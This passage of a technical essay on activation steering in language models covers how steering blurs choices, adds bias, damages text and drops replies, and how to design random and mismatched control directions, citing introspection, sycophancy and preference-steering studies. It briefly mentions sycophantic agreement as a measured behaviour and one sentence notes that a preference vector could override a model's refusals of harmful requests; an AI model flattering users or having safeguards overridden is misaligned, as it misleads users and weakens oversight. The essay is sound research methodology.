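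Reduced sharpness also differs from the flipping noise described earlier. If the model names the wrong slot in 24% of runs, no share can exceed 0.76, however large the lead. With halved sharpness, a pair with a lead of 8 still has a share of 0.98.

The most direct evidence for lost sharpness comes from yes/no questions. Anthropic researchers added the vector for a concept such as "oceans" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* repeated the experiment with 14 open-weight models, 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. It also asked questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", to which an ocean vector is irrelevant. For each question, it compared the logits of YES and NO, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The YES logit minus the NO logit is the log-odds of YES, so the formula above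 applies with two answers in place of two tasks.

Counting YES and NO answers would have missed much of the effect. If the log-odds of YES start at −8 and a vector adds 3, the chance of YES rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, and the model still answers NO almost every time. On a question that starts at −1, the same shift raises the chance from 27% to 88%.

Injection tended to move answers towards YES on questions where the answer was obviously NO. Either a bias towards YES or a general loss of certainty could cause this, so the post also tested questions where the answer was obviously YES, such as whether the Earth is round. A bias should move these answers further towards YES, while a loss of certainty should move them towards NO. Gemma-27B and Qwen-8B moved strongly towards NO, but Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B moved towards YES. The pattern was clearer when the post plotted each question by its log-odds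 before injection. Large gaps between YES and NO shrank whichever answer the model had favoured, which the post calls a regression toward uncertainty.

A researcher behind *Latent Introspection* (2026) objected in the comments that the post leaves steering on while the model answers, which adds noise as the model produces YES or NO. *Latent Introspection* instead injects a concept into earlier text and removes the vector before asking the question. It reports that, in this set-up, accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised a Qwen 32B model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Injecting a vector into earlier text therefore doesn't have to ruin the model's ability to answer. Running the post's factual questions with the vector removed before the answer would show how much of the lost sharpness comes from steering the answer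 itself.

The same distinction matters in preference experiments. Gilg and colleagues added their vectors only to the task tokens, and a random direction of the same size had no effect on the choice. This may be partly because the steering was limited to those tokens, but its low strength, at most 6% of the typical norm, may matter just as much.

### Correcting for regression to uncertainty

If lost sharpness follows a regular pattern, a researcher can estimate it on control questions and subtract it. Let g be a question's log-odds without steering. When the vector changes the sharpness from 1 to s and adds a bias b, the log-odds shift by

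$$\Delta = (s - 1)\,g + b$$

This is a straight line in g. The researcher asks a set of factual questions with and without the vector, plots each shift against g, and fits a line. The slope estimates the loss of sharpness, and the intercept estimates the added bias. For each target question, the researcher subtracts the shift that the line predicts at that question's g from the observed shift, which leaves the part that the general pattern doesn't explain.

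Suppose the line has a slope of −0.4 and an intercept of 0.5. If a target question starts at −5 and the vector moves it up by 4, the line predicts a shift of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, leaving a remainder of 1.5. Now suppose we subtract the average shift of the controls instead. If half of the controls start at +8 and half at −8, the compression cancels in their average and leaves only 0.5. The remainder would then be 3.5, because the average doesn't account for the target question starting on the NO side, where it had room to move up.

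In the lighthouse experiment, the control questions would be pairs without a poem. Showing each pair in both orders automatically gives starting points on both sides of zero. Yes/no questions need deliberate balancing, because you can't separate the slope from the intercept if every answer is a firm NO.

Sampling noise can produce a false slope. With 50 runs per pair, a log-odds of 2 has a standard error of about 0.4. Pairs that looked extreme in the unsteered runs did so partly by chance, so they tend to look less extreme in any new set of runs, steered or not. *Introspection or entropy?* avoids this by reading the logits directly. An experiment that samples its verdicts needs a second set of unsteered runs to measure how much of the shrinkage comes from noise alone.

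The correction also assumes that control and target questions with the same g are equally easy to disturb. A question about the model's own feelings may be easier to disturb than one about the shape of the Earth, even when the model starts out equally sure of both answers. Any effect that remains after the correction is therefore a reason to look further, but not yet proof that the vector's meaning caused it.

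### Why a stronger push can blur a choice

The regression describes how much sharpness a model loses, but it doesn't explain why. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on where activations normally lie. For a prompt with two matched completions, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, they compute the log-odds of one against the other as they vary a multiplier m on the steering vector. In two older models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds rise almost linearly, then bend and level off.

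In their account, training confines activations to a limited region, and the later layers work reliably only on activations in or near it. A small push stays close to the region and changes the preference. A large one takes the activations outside, where the later layers read them less and less well. Xu and colleagues express this with a validity factor D(m), which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the push grows:

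$$\text{log-odds} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

The number α measures how far the vector points along the preference in question, β is the lead without steering, and b is a constant. One simple version of the factor is

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{m^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where L sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and p how steeply it drops. Take a lead of 2, with b = 0, L = 25 and p = 1. For a relevant vector with α = 1, the log-odds climb from 2 to about 3.7 near m = 3.4, then fall to 2.4 at m = 10. With p = ½ they would level off at high strength, as the measured curves do.

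For an irrelevant vector, α is 0 and the rising part disappears. The log-odds start at 2, drop to 1 at m = 5 and reach 0.4 at m = 10, so the poem's share falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and then to 0.60. D(m) now takes the place of s, and the decay account becomes a theory of lost sharpness. It predicts that the loss depends on how far the vector pushes the activations from their usual region, which may differ between two vectors of equal length.

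The formula fits well, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.95 in most settings. This is weaker support than it looks, because the full version uses nine adjustable numbers to fit one smooth curve, including separate values of L and p for each direction of the push. Applying a fitted curve to new questions is a harder test, and the results were uneven. For vectors made from a difference of averages in Gemma-2-9B, R² was 0.99 on questions about power-seeking and −0.14 on questions about psychopathy, which is worse than always predicting the average. All the vectors were built to move some concept, so the case α = 0 is an inference from the formula.

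In *Detecting the Disturbance*, however, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tracked injected vectors through Llama-3.1-8B and found that later layers gradually remove them, bringing the activations closer to the unsteered ones. A weak vector added at an early layer may therefore do little harm to the answer. If so, the damage depends on the layer as well as the strength.

### A push towards one slot or one answer

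A vector can also change b, the bias toward slot A. If it raises b from 0 to 1.5, the poem's log-odds become 3.5 in slot A and 0.5 in slot B. The corresponding shares are 0.97 and 0.62, so the pooled share drops from 0.88 to 0.80, even though the model's preference and sharpness haven't changed. Averaging the shares over both orders therefore doesn't remove the effect of the bias. As with the slot bonus earlier, averaging the log-odds instead recovers the lead of 2, and half the difference between them gives the bias of 1.5.

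A loss of sharpness can look like an increase in position bias. Suppose a model has a small, constant slot bias, b, of 0.5, and the poem wins 92% of its runs from slot A and 82% from slot B. If a vector cuts the sharpness to a quarter, the poem wins 73% from slot A and 50% from slot B. The gap between the slots grows from 10 to 23 points even though b hasn't changed, because the same bias has more effect when the model barely distinguishes between the tasks.

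Hahami and colleagues found what looks like a pure shift towards answering YES. They injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and asked it yes/no questions. One was whether it had detected a thought, and the others were factual questions with the answer NO. At the first layer and the highest strength, the log-odds of YES rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. They conclude that the injection makes the model more likely to answer YES to any yes/no question.

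Their controls can't fully support that conclusion, because every factual question had the answer NO, so an added bias and lost sharpness could both move the answers towards zero. The detection question started at −3.96, and either adding 3.19 through b or cutting s to about a fifth brings it to −0.77. Lost sharpness should move questions more the further they start from zero, so the almost equal shifts favour an added bias, unless both kinds of question started from similar values. Injections at layer 8 and later also count against lost sharpness as the full explanation, because they moved the answers by 0.1 to 0.4 towards NO on average, further from zero.

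In larger models, by contrast, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found little general bias towards YES when they injected 821 concepts into Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). On plain questions whose answer was NO, injection made YES less likely relative to NO. *Introspection or entropy?* found that a 235B Qwen model also moved towards NO on questions whose answer was YES. If both results hold for the same model, they look more like a bias towards NO than lost sharpness.

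A bias can also depend on the judge prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald wrapped absurd questions in the same story about injected thoughts, Qwen sometimes answered YES. At one layer and strength, it did so in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Plain factual controls would not have revealed this. A correction for position bias based on one template may therefore be wrong for another.

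In theory, added bias dominates at very high strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that when a vector acts on every token and its strength grows without limit, the logits approach fixed values that depend only on the vector, not the prompt. In the formula, s goes to 0 and b becomes constant, so the model would choose slot A at the same rate for every pair. The favoured slot would depend on the vector, and another random draw could favour the other one.

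When the vector acts on the tokens of only one option, its effect may follow that option when the options change places. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector at different strengths into two sentences, and the model identified the sentence with the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, even after they swapped the strengths. In a related test, every attention head in the layer after the injection shifted its attention most towards the sentence with the injection. A meaningless vector could therefore make one task stand out, and the model might choose or avoid it for that reason. This is speculative, because Hahami and colleagues asked about injections rather than preferences, and the random direction tested by Gilg and colleagues had no such effect.

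### Damaged text

When a separate judge grades two answers, steering can change the verdict by making one of them worse. For example, the steered answer may stay on topic but repeat itself or break off early. If this lowers the log-odds that the judge picks it by 1.15, a win rate of 88% falls to 70%. This can happen even if neither the steered model's preferences nor the judge's standards have changed.

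Xu and colleagues separate a model's tendency towards a concept from its ability to produce a coherent, relevant reply in the requested format. They call this ability utility, in a different sense from the utilities above. It usually peaks near zero steering strength and declines as steering gets stronger in either direction. They warn that incoherent completions can hide the intended effect when researchers measure it from the text.

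*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives another reason to expect almost any vector to do some damage. It measures damage by cross-entropy, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small push in either direction can only raise it, by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the push's strength. The paper proves this for vectors made from a difference of averages in a simplified model. The same calculation works for a random vector, provided it moves some logits more than others. In experiments on real language models, cross-entropy was roughly U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at high strengths.

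Steering with both a vector and its negative can help show why a verdict changed. If the vector increases the model's preference for poems, its negative should reduce it. If the vector only damages the text, answers steered with either sign should lose more often to unsteered answers. If steering makes the judge less able to distinguish between options, the share of verdicts for one option will probably move towards one half under both signs, whereas an added bias should reverse direction with the vector. These patterns may break down at high strengths, where the model's response is no longer close to linear.

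*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives direct evidence that damaged text can disturb a judge's labels. In its experiments, a judge decided whether steered completions showed a concept such as joy. The share judged to show it mostly rose smoothly with steering strength, but some curves deviated where the output degenerated and punctuation had become the most likely next token. It is less certain that milder damage, which a person might not notice, makes an answer lose many comparisons, and this depends on the judge as well as the text.

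### Answers that drop out of the count

Steered models also produce more replies that can't be scored. Most experiments exclude these replies, which is harmless only if they would have favored each option at the same rate as the scored replies.

Say the model takes up the poem in 88 of 100 runs and the invoices in 12. A vector garbles half of the poems, because free verse falls apart easily, and a quarter of the invoice lists. The script can then read 44 poems and 9 lists, and it reports a share of 0.83. In general, if a fraction $k_1$ of the replies for one option remains readable and $k_2$ for the other, the log-odds shift by

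$$\ln\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

The shift here is ln(0.5/0.75), or about −0.4. It is the same in both orders and affects every pair with a poem in it, so it looks like a small change of preference. The number of missing replies shows that it isn't one. Here 47 are missing, so the true share of poems could be anywhere from 0.44, if the missing replies were all invoices, to 0.91, if they were all poems.

Lederman and Mahowald sorted every reply by coherence and calculated detection rates without the garbled, off-topic and hallucinated ones. Coherence fell as steering strength rose. They kept a strength in the analysis if at least 5% of the replies were coherent at every layer and the detection rate reached at least 25% somewhere. Dropping garbled replies makes sense for a question about introspection, since they contain no answer. But in a preference experiment, a rate based on one reply in twenty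 would be very weak evidence about the other nineteen.

Gilg and colleagues also calculated their choice rates only from runs in which the model responded. Refusals stayed close to the unsteered level, so they can't account for a swing in the choice rate from 0.01 to 0.99. They had reason to check, because the same vector could override the model's refusals of harmful requests in another test. After a coherence check, they also restricted the range of steering strengths they displayed. This limits the problem of incoherent responses, though they chose the range after looking at the results.

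There is direct evidence that replies drop out under steering. Whether they drop out unevenly will vary between experiments, and researchers can check by reading a sample of the missing replies.

### Accidental overlap

A random vector can also overlap slightly with a direction that affects the verdict. In a space with n dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap is 1/64, or 1.6%. If a true preference vector of a certain length raises the log-odds by 4, a random vector of the same length would typically change them by about 0.06 through this overlap. That change would move the poem's share from 0.88 to 0.89 at most.

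Overlap with a single direction is a poor explanation for a large effect from a random vector, but a better one for vectors built from real texts. For example, a supposedly unrelated vector made by contrasting cooking recipes with tax forms may also capture the difference between enjoyable and tedious work, which is relevant to a choice between poems and invoices.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared random vectors with vectors perpendicular to a trait's steering vector, all of the same length. The perpendicular vectors moved the logits 27% to 53% less. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is already almost perpendicular to the trait's vector, so accidental overlap with the trait can't explain the gap. The two kinds of vector must differ in some other way, which means that vectors of equal length can move the logits by different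 amounts.

The table applies the formula to an experiment in which the model makes its own choice. The second pair contains no poem and starts with a lead of 4. The table omits damaged text because no separate judge grades the replies.

| What the vector does | Poem's share from slot A | Poem's share from slot B | Second pair, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
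| Halves the sharpness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Adds 1.5 to the log-odds of slot A | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Garbles half of the poems and a quarter of everything else | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Lowers the utility of poems by 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The last row fits both a real change of preference and an accidental overlap, since a vector that happens to point away from poems does make the model like them less. More data from the same vector can't separate the two explanations, but testing a new random vector can, because it is unlikely to overlap with the same preference in the same direction.

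## Designing the control: random, unrelated and mismatched directions

Suppose a vector meant to make a model like poems less lowers the poem's share from 0.88 to 0.70. In the same experiment, irrelevant directions lower it to 0.84 on average. That average fall of 0.04 is the general disturbance effect, and the remaining 0.14 of the vector's 0.18 fall is the direction-specific effect. If the pairs start from very different shares, it's better to do this subtraction in log-odds.

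How much the 0.14 is worth depends on which irrelevant directions the researcher used and how much their effects varied.

### Running the control

The controls should get everything the tested vector gets, apart from its direction:

1. Choose the layer, strength, token positions and rules for unusable replies on one set of pairs, then freeze them.
2. Draw at least 19 control directions and scale each to the length of the tested vector.
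3. Add each one at the same layer and tokens, with the same signs.
4. Run a new set of pairs, in both orders and equally often, with the tested vector, with each control and without steering.
5. Compare the tested vector's shift with the shifts of all the controls, and not only with their average.

When an experiment steers the two options differently, the control should use the same signs. In their main experiment, Gilg and colleagues add the preference vector to one task's tokens and subtract it from the other's, so a fair control does the same with a random vector. Adding the random vector to both tasks would disturb the model's processing of the text as much, but it would not introduce a difference between the tasks.

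Freezing the settings in step 1 prevents an unfair advantage over the controls. A researcher who tries nine strengths and keeps the one with the largest effect has partly selected for luck, while the controls get no such selection. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four small models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts). Raj picked each layer and strength on one set of questions, then froze the 109 resulting settings before running the controls. The average gain was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on new ones, so selection had hardly inflated it.

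A rule for choosing the steering strength can also limit the damage. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) steer judges that score single answers. They use the strength that moves the scores most while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid and the answers in roughly their original ranking. The controls should then use the strength chosen for the tested vector, since searching separately for each control would mean comparing vectors of different lengths.

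The rules for handling unusable replies need the same care. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a model as it wrote stories and kept short, truncated and degenerate stories in their main measure. This prevents replies from dropping out unevenly, but it counts a broken story as one with few events of the target type.

#### Equal length or equal disruption

Two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so a tested vector may still disrupt it more than a control of equal length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) match the disruption instead. They use the KL divergence to measure how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral prompts. The divergence is 0 if the steered and unsteered models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. When the steering is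 weak, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length. If a random vector of length 10 causes a quarter of the tested vector's divergence, doubling its length to 20 makes the two divergences roughly equal.

Giving the random controls the same norm as the tested vector tests whether any vector of that length would have had the effect. Matching their divergence instead tests whether any vector that disrupts the model as much would have had it, which is usually harder to rule out. In Raj's experiments, the tested vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its random controls in 96% of the settings with matched norms and in 84% with matched divergences. A match is not always possible, and 18% of the attempts failed for one of the four models.

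The neutral prompts can't include the pairs under test, because matching on them would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. But ordinary chat prompts may be too different from the test pairs, since a vector could leave chat intact and still disrupt the choice between "Task A" and "Task B". Pairs that use the same template but don't include a poem seem a sensible compromise.

### What each kind of control rules out

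| Control direction | How to make it | What could explain the result if the tested vector doesn't beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution | Any push of this size |
| Covariance-matched | Draw two artificial activations that vary like real ones, and subtract | Any push along directions in which activations normally vary |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the labels in each pair of texts by coin toss, then average as before | The texts and the method, without a consistent meaning |
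| Unrelated | Contrast real texts on another subject, such as summer and winter weather reports | Any coherent difference between texts |
| Mismatched | Build the vector in the same way for another person or concept | Whatever such vectors have in common |

#### Why isotropic vectors are a weak test

An isotropic vector is equally likely to point in any direction. In n dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so the typical cosine there is about 0.014. Luo and colleagues measured almost the same figure in Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream is slightly narrower.

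An isotropic vector has a weakness as a control, even though it has little in common with the tested vector. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. A vector built from real texts lies mostly along the directions where activations vary, and the later layers have learned to respond to differences there. Most of an isotropic vector's length lies along the other directions.

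Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared control directions in a small, old model. They drew pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between the two as a control direction. At equal length, these vectors changed the model's predictions more than isotropic random vectors did. The difference between two real activations from unrelated texts had nearly the same effect, so researchers can use that instead of estimating a covariance matrix. They also corrected an earlier baseline that pointed from the current activation towards a random one. That vector subtracts the current activation as well as adding a new one, which made the baseline look stronger than it should.

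The choice of control can change the conclusion of a study. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 questions with two possible answers, and it shifted the log-odds by 4.23 on average. They then tried 320 vectors of each of three kinds, all matched for disruption. The tested vector's shift was far above the 95th percentile for isotropic vectors (2.35), but only slightly above it for random vectors made only from the eight directions in which activations varied most (3.84) and for vectors made with shuffled labels (4.12).

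The isotropic vectors also produced an average shift of 1.12 towards the intended answer, about a quarter of the tested vector's effect. A researcher who compared the tested vector only with no steering would have attributed that quarter of the effect to the vector's meaning.

The study also measured each control's cosine similarity to the tested vector. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 had, on average, 73% of the tested vector's effect. For isotropic random vectors, a cosine of 0.3 is 21 standard deviations from the mean, so no realistic number of draws would include one. A larger effect than isotropic vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the tested direction works better than loosely related ones. The 73% average mixes different kinds of control and comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it may not carry over to other experiments.

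In Raj's experiments, by contrast, isotropic random vectors had an average effect of only 0.001. The average could be this small even if the vectors changed the answers, because Raj counts a change as positive when it goes in the intended direction, and the 109 settings include pushes both towards and away from a behaviour. A random vector that pulls answers towards one half therefore counts as a gain in some settings and a loss in others, and the two largely cancel in the average.

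#### Shuffled labels can bring the tested vector back

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts and the method the same and is meant to remove only the consistent meaning, but it can reproduce the tested direction. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of texts, and every pair has exactly the same difference in activations, u. If coin tosses keep 54 pairs and swap 46, the average is 0.08u, and scaling it to the original length turns it back into u. Any split other than 50 to 50 produces either the tested vector or its negative.

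Real differences vary from pair to pair, so the overlap is smaller but can still be large. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested vector. Four of the shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the tested vector, but all four were similar to it in direction, with cosines above 0.8.

They give an approximation for the standard deviation of this cosine:

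$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the average difference scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. If all the differences lie along one line, $A$ is 1. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more texts won't fix the problem. Across 21 combinations of texts, layer and model, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Researchers can calculate the overlap from stored activations, without rerunning the model, and should report it with the result.

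Swapping exactly half of the pairs may fix this. In the example with identical differences, the average is then zero, so there is nothing to scale up. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, swapping eight pairs in every block of 16. The overlap should also shrink with real texts, but the amount would need to be measured in each case.

Because of this overlap, shuffled labels are often the hardest control to beat. Raj's vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their shuffled-label controls in only 72% of the settings. Beating this control is good evidence of a specific effect, but narrowly failing to beat it does little to rule one out.

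#### Unrelated and mismatched directions

An unrelated direction comes from real texts and has a coherent meaning, so it is among the directions the model responds to. But the researcher has to judge what counts as unrelated, and the example of recipes and tax forms shows how easily that judgment can go wrong. It is safer to use many topics and check each vector's cosine with the tested one. Even a low cosine doesn't guarantee that a direction is unrelated in its effect, because two vectors can affect the same choice through different mechanisms.

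A mismatched direction is deliberately chosen to be closer to the tested vector than a random or unrelated direction would be. For a vector meant to make the model prefer poems, the mismatched controls could be vectors meant to make it prefer spreadsheets, crosswords or long division. If they raise the share of choices that go to the poem just as much, the tested vector may only make the model more inclined to start any task it is given. *Inside the Unfair Judge* uses this kind of control on judges, replacing the vector for one type of bias with the vector for another. This helps rule out the possibility that a vector merely raises or lowers every score.

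### UPSHIFT: steering with the wrong person's preferences

Mismatched directions are especially useful when the claim is about one person. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) build a steering vector for each user of a chatbot. For each conversation, they take the activations of a reply the model gave after the user's feedback and subtract those of its first reply. They average these differences over the user's conversations and add the average to the model's activations when it answers a new question, which should make the answer suit that user better.

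Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a public LinkedIn page. Every user had 60 conversations with each of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same user's profile, then compared replies on new topics, with no labels showing which were steered. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The best version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's average rating from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered model.

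That gain could come from vectors that contain nothing personal. Replies after feedback may be more specific or detailed for any user, and steering with a vector that captured only this could please all 40. Comparing against isotropic vectors wouldn't rule this out, since there's no reason for a random vector to make replies more specific. So Wang and colleagues chose five users and steered the model for each of them with the vectors of five other users, at the same strength. The user's own vector scored higher by 32 to 72 points on Qwen3-8B, depending on the strength and the version of the method, and by 37 to 105 on Qwen3-32B. Leads of this size correspond to winning 55% to 65% of direct comparisons.

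They conclude that the gains come from a direction specific to the user, but most of the improvement seems to come from what the users' vectors share. The full gain on Qwen3-8B was 241 points. Even if the largest gap between a user's own vector and a stranger's, 72 points, belonged to the best version, the stranger's vector would have kept about 170 of those points. On Qwen3-32B, the same calculation leaves about 145 of 250 points. The subtraction is rough because the gain is an average over 40 users and the gap an average over five.

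The user's own vector won at every strength and in every version. But these results all rely on the same five users, so they don't independently confirm each other. All 40 vectors already existed, and using the other 39 as controls for every user would have given a much firmer answer, though it would have required testing 1,560 combinations of user and vector. The paper also lists random directions among its controls but reports no results for them.

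Another control reverses the vector's sign. Over all 40 users, the vector beat its own negative by up to 240 points on Qwen3-8B and 282 on Qwen3-32B. This rules out general damage from steering as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the vector is specific to a user, since a vector that improved replies for everyone would also beat its negative.

#### When the vector itself has the wrong label

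Control directions can't show whether the tested vector does what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues checked this by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector against sycophancy should help the model give the correct answer in the first case and do no harm in the second. They tested the vector in two models, with two ways of scoring the answers. The score for the correct answer rose in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but it fell in three of them when the user was right, so the vector may simply have made the model disagree with users.

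A preference experiment can use the same idea. If a vector is supposed to make the model like poems, the researcher can add pairs in which the prompt asks which task the model likes least. Steering should then make the model pick the poem less often. If the model still picks it more often, the vector may be making it choose the word "poem" whatever the question.

### Comparing the tested vector with the whole spread

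Suppose the tested vector is really just another irrelevant direction. With K controls, its shift is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all K + 1 vectors, so it comes first with probability 1/(K + 1). In general, if m controls have a shift at least as large as the tested vector's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{K + 1}$$

With one control, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and with five it is 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and with 19 the tested vector must have a larger effect than all of them. With 99 controls, the p-value is still 0.05 if four of them match or exceed the tested vector's effect.

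Testing against several kinds of control requires even more control vectors. Luo and colleagues used three kinds, multiplied the smallest of the three p-values by three as a correction, and required the result to be below 0.01. Their first screen had 100 vectors of each kind, so the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, and no vector could have passed. With 320 of each kind, the lowest possible value was about 0.009.

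Many studies use far fewer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and reports its main result separately for each. The standardized effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever control it subtracted. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also uses five, and it found that the few broken replies under random steering did not all come from one direction. Five controls can be persuasive when an effect is far outside their spread, but this assumes that a sixth would look much like the others. Jung and colleagues use a single random vector, which gives no information about the spread.

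The p-value applies only to the kind of control vector used in the ranking. A vector built from real texts was unlikely to behave like an isotropic one, so a small p-value against isotropic vectors rejects a hypothesis that few people held.

#### Why an interval over trials is too narrow

Let one irrelevant direction give the poem a share near 0.5 in 600 trials. The sampling error is √(0.25/600), or about 0.02. Now suppose that irrelevant directions also differ among themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in their true shares. The measured share for a fresh irrelevant direction then has a spread of

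$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.054$$

Suppose the tested vector gives a share of 0.58 and the controls average 0.50. The difference of 0.08 is only 1.5 times the controls' spread of 0.054. If the shares follow a normal curve, about one irrelevant direction in seven would land at least that far from the average. The usual 95% interval over trials runs from 0.54 to 0.62, which excludes 0.50 and makes the result look more secure than it is.

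The interval over trials shows how much the result would vary if the researcher ran the same vector again, but not how much it would vary with another irrelevant vector, which is what the control is meant to measure. Running ten times as many trials on one direction would reduce the spread only from 0.054 to 0.050, so it is better to add directions. With 600 control trials, running them all on one direction gives an average with an error of 0.054, while running 30 on each of 20 directions gives an error of 0.023. To rank the tested vector against the controls, however, the researcher needs as many trials for each control as for the tested vector. With fewer, the extra noise widens the spread of the controls and can hide a real effect.

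Trials on the same pair aren't independent either. A model that strongly prefers the poem to the invoices will choose it in nearly every run of that pair, so four runs give less information than one run each of four different pairs. Gilg and colleagues calculate their intervals over 600 trials, which come from at most 150 pairs. This makes no practical difference for a shift as large as theirs, but for a shift of a few points, the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole pairs instead of single trials.

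#### Checking that the test can be passed

A tested vector that falls inside the spread of the controls may have no specific effect, or the experiment may have been too weak to find one. Luo and colleagues therefore ran their test on a vector with an obvious effect: it makes the model continue English text in French. That vector passed in both models they tried. In the lighthouse experiment, a researcher could build a similar check from prompts that tell the model to avoid poems. If even the resulting vector doesn't stand out from the controls, a negative result for a subtler vector is only weak evidence that it has no effect.

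### Removing a direction is a different question

Adding a vector tests whether a push along some direction can change the model's choice. It doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when nobody pushes. To test that, the researcher removes the direction by subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this idea to a property such as a word's part of speech. It trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this with new classifiers. It then measures how the model's behaviour has changed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method assumes the removal takes out the property and leaves everything else in place.

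A control for that assumption has to remove irrelevant directions too. Adding random vectors isn't enough, because removing a direction subtracts part of the current activation, which is a different kind of disturbance. Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations that subtract the current activation changed the model's output more than equally long ones that don't.

Isotropic random directions are an even weaker control when an experiment removes directions than when it adds them. If an activation in Gemma-3-27B has norm 200, removing one isotropic direction typically takes out a component of length 200 × 0.014, or less than 3. Removing a direction built from real texts might take out a component of length 20, so almost any such direction would look important next to the random one. A fairer control removes the same number of unrelated directions, chosen so that the activations are about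 as large along them as along the directions being tested.

Controls have overturned results of this kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated-classifier method with random removals. In two of three cases, the random removals hurt the model's main task more than removing the property did, so the damage wasn't evidence that the model had been using the property. With mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, random removals didn't do more damage than removing the property.

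Removal is also harder to interpret in preference experiments. If the model relies on a preference direction, removing it should move the poem's share towards one half, but so would making the model less able to tell the options apart. Removal also can't be repeated with the sign reversed, so more of the argument depends on the controls. If the share doesn't move, the direction may still matter. Gilg and colleagues report that several perpendicular directions each track the model's preferences, so if one were removed, the model could still use the others.

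## Experiments that steer the judged system

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks and found that a random direction of the same length as their steering vector had no effect. Jung and colleagues steered another model while it wrote stories, and a random direction lowered their main measure by 6.6 points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in where the vector acts, how long it acts and what the researchers measure. Some measures barely change when the model is disturbed in a general way.

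### A random direction that did nothing

Gilg and colleagues built their vector from the model's own choices. They fitted utilities to Gemma's choices between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, and then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the task prompt:

$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b$$

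Here x is the activation, b is a constant, and the list of weights w is the preference vector. The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities, and 0.83 when the tasks came from topics left out of its training.

Other researchers build such vectors from texts. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing average activations over stories written around particular emotions, and steering with these directions changed what the model wrote.

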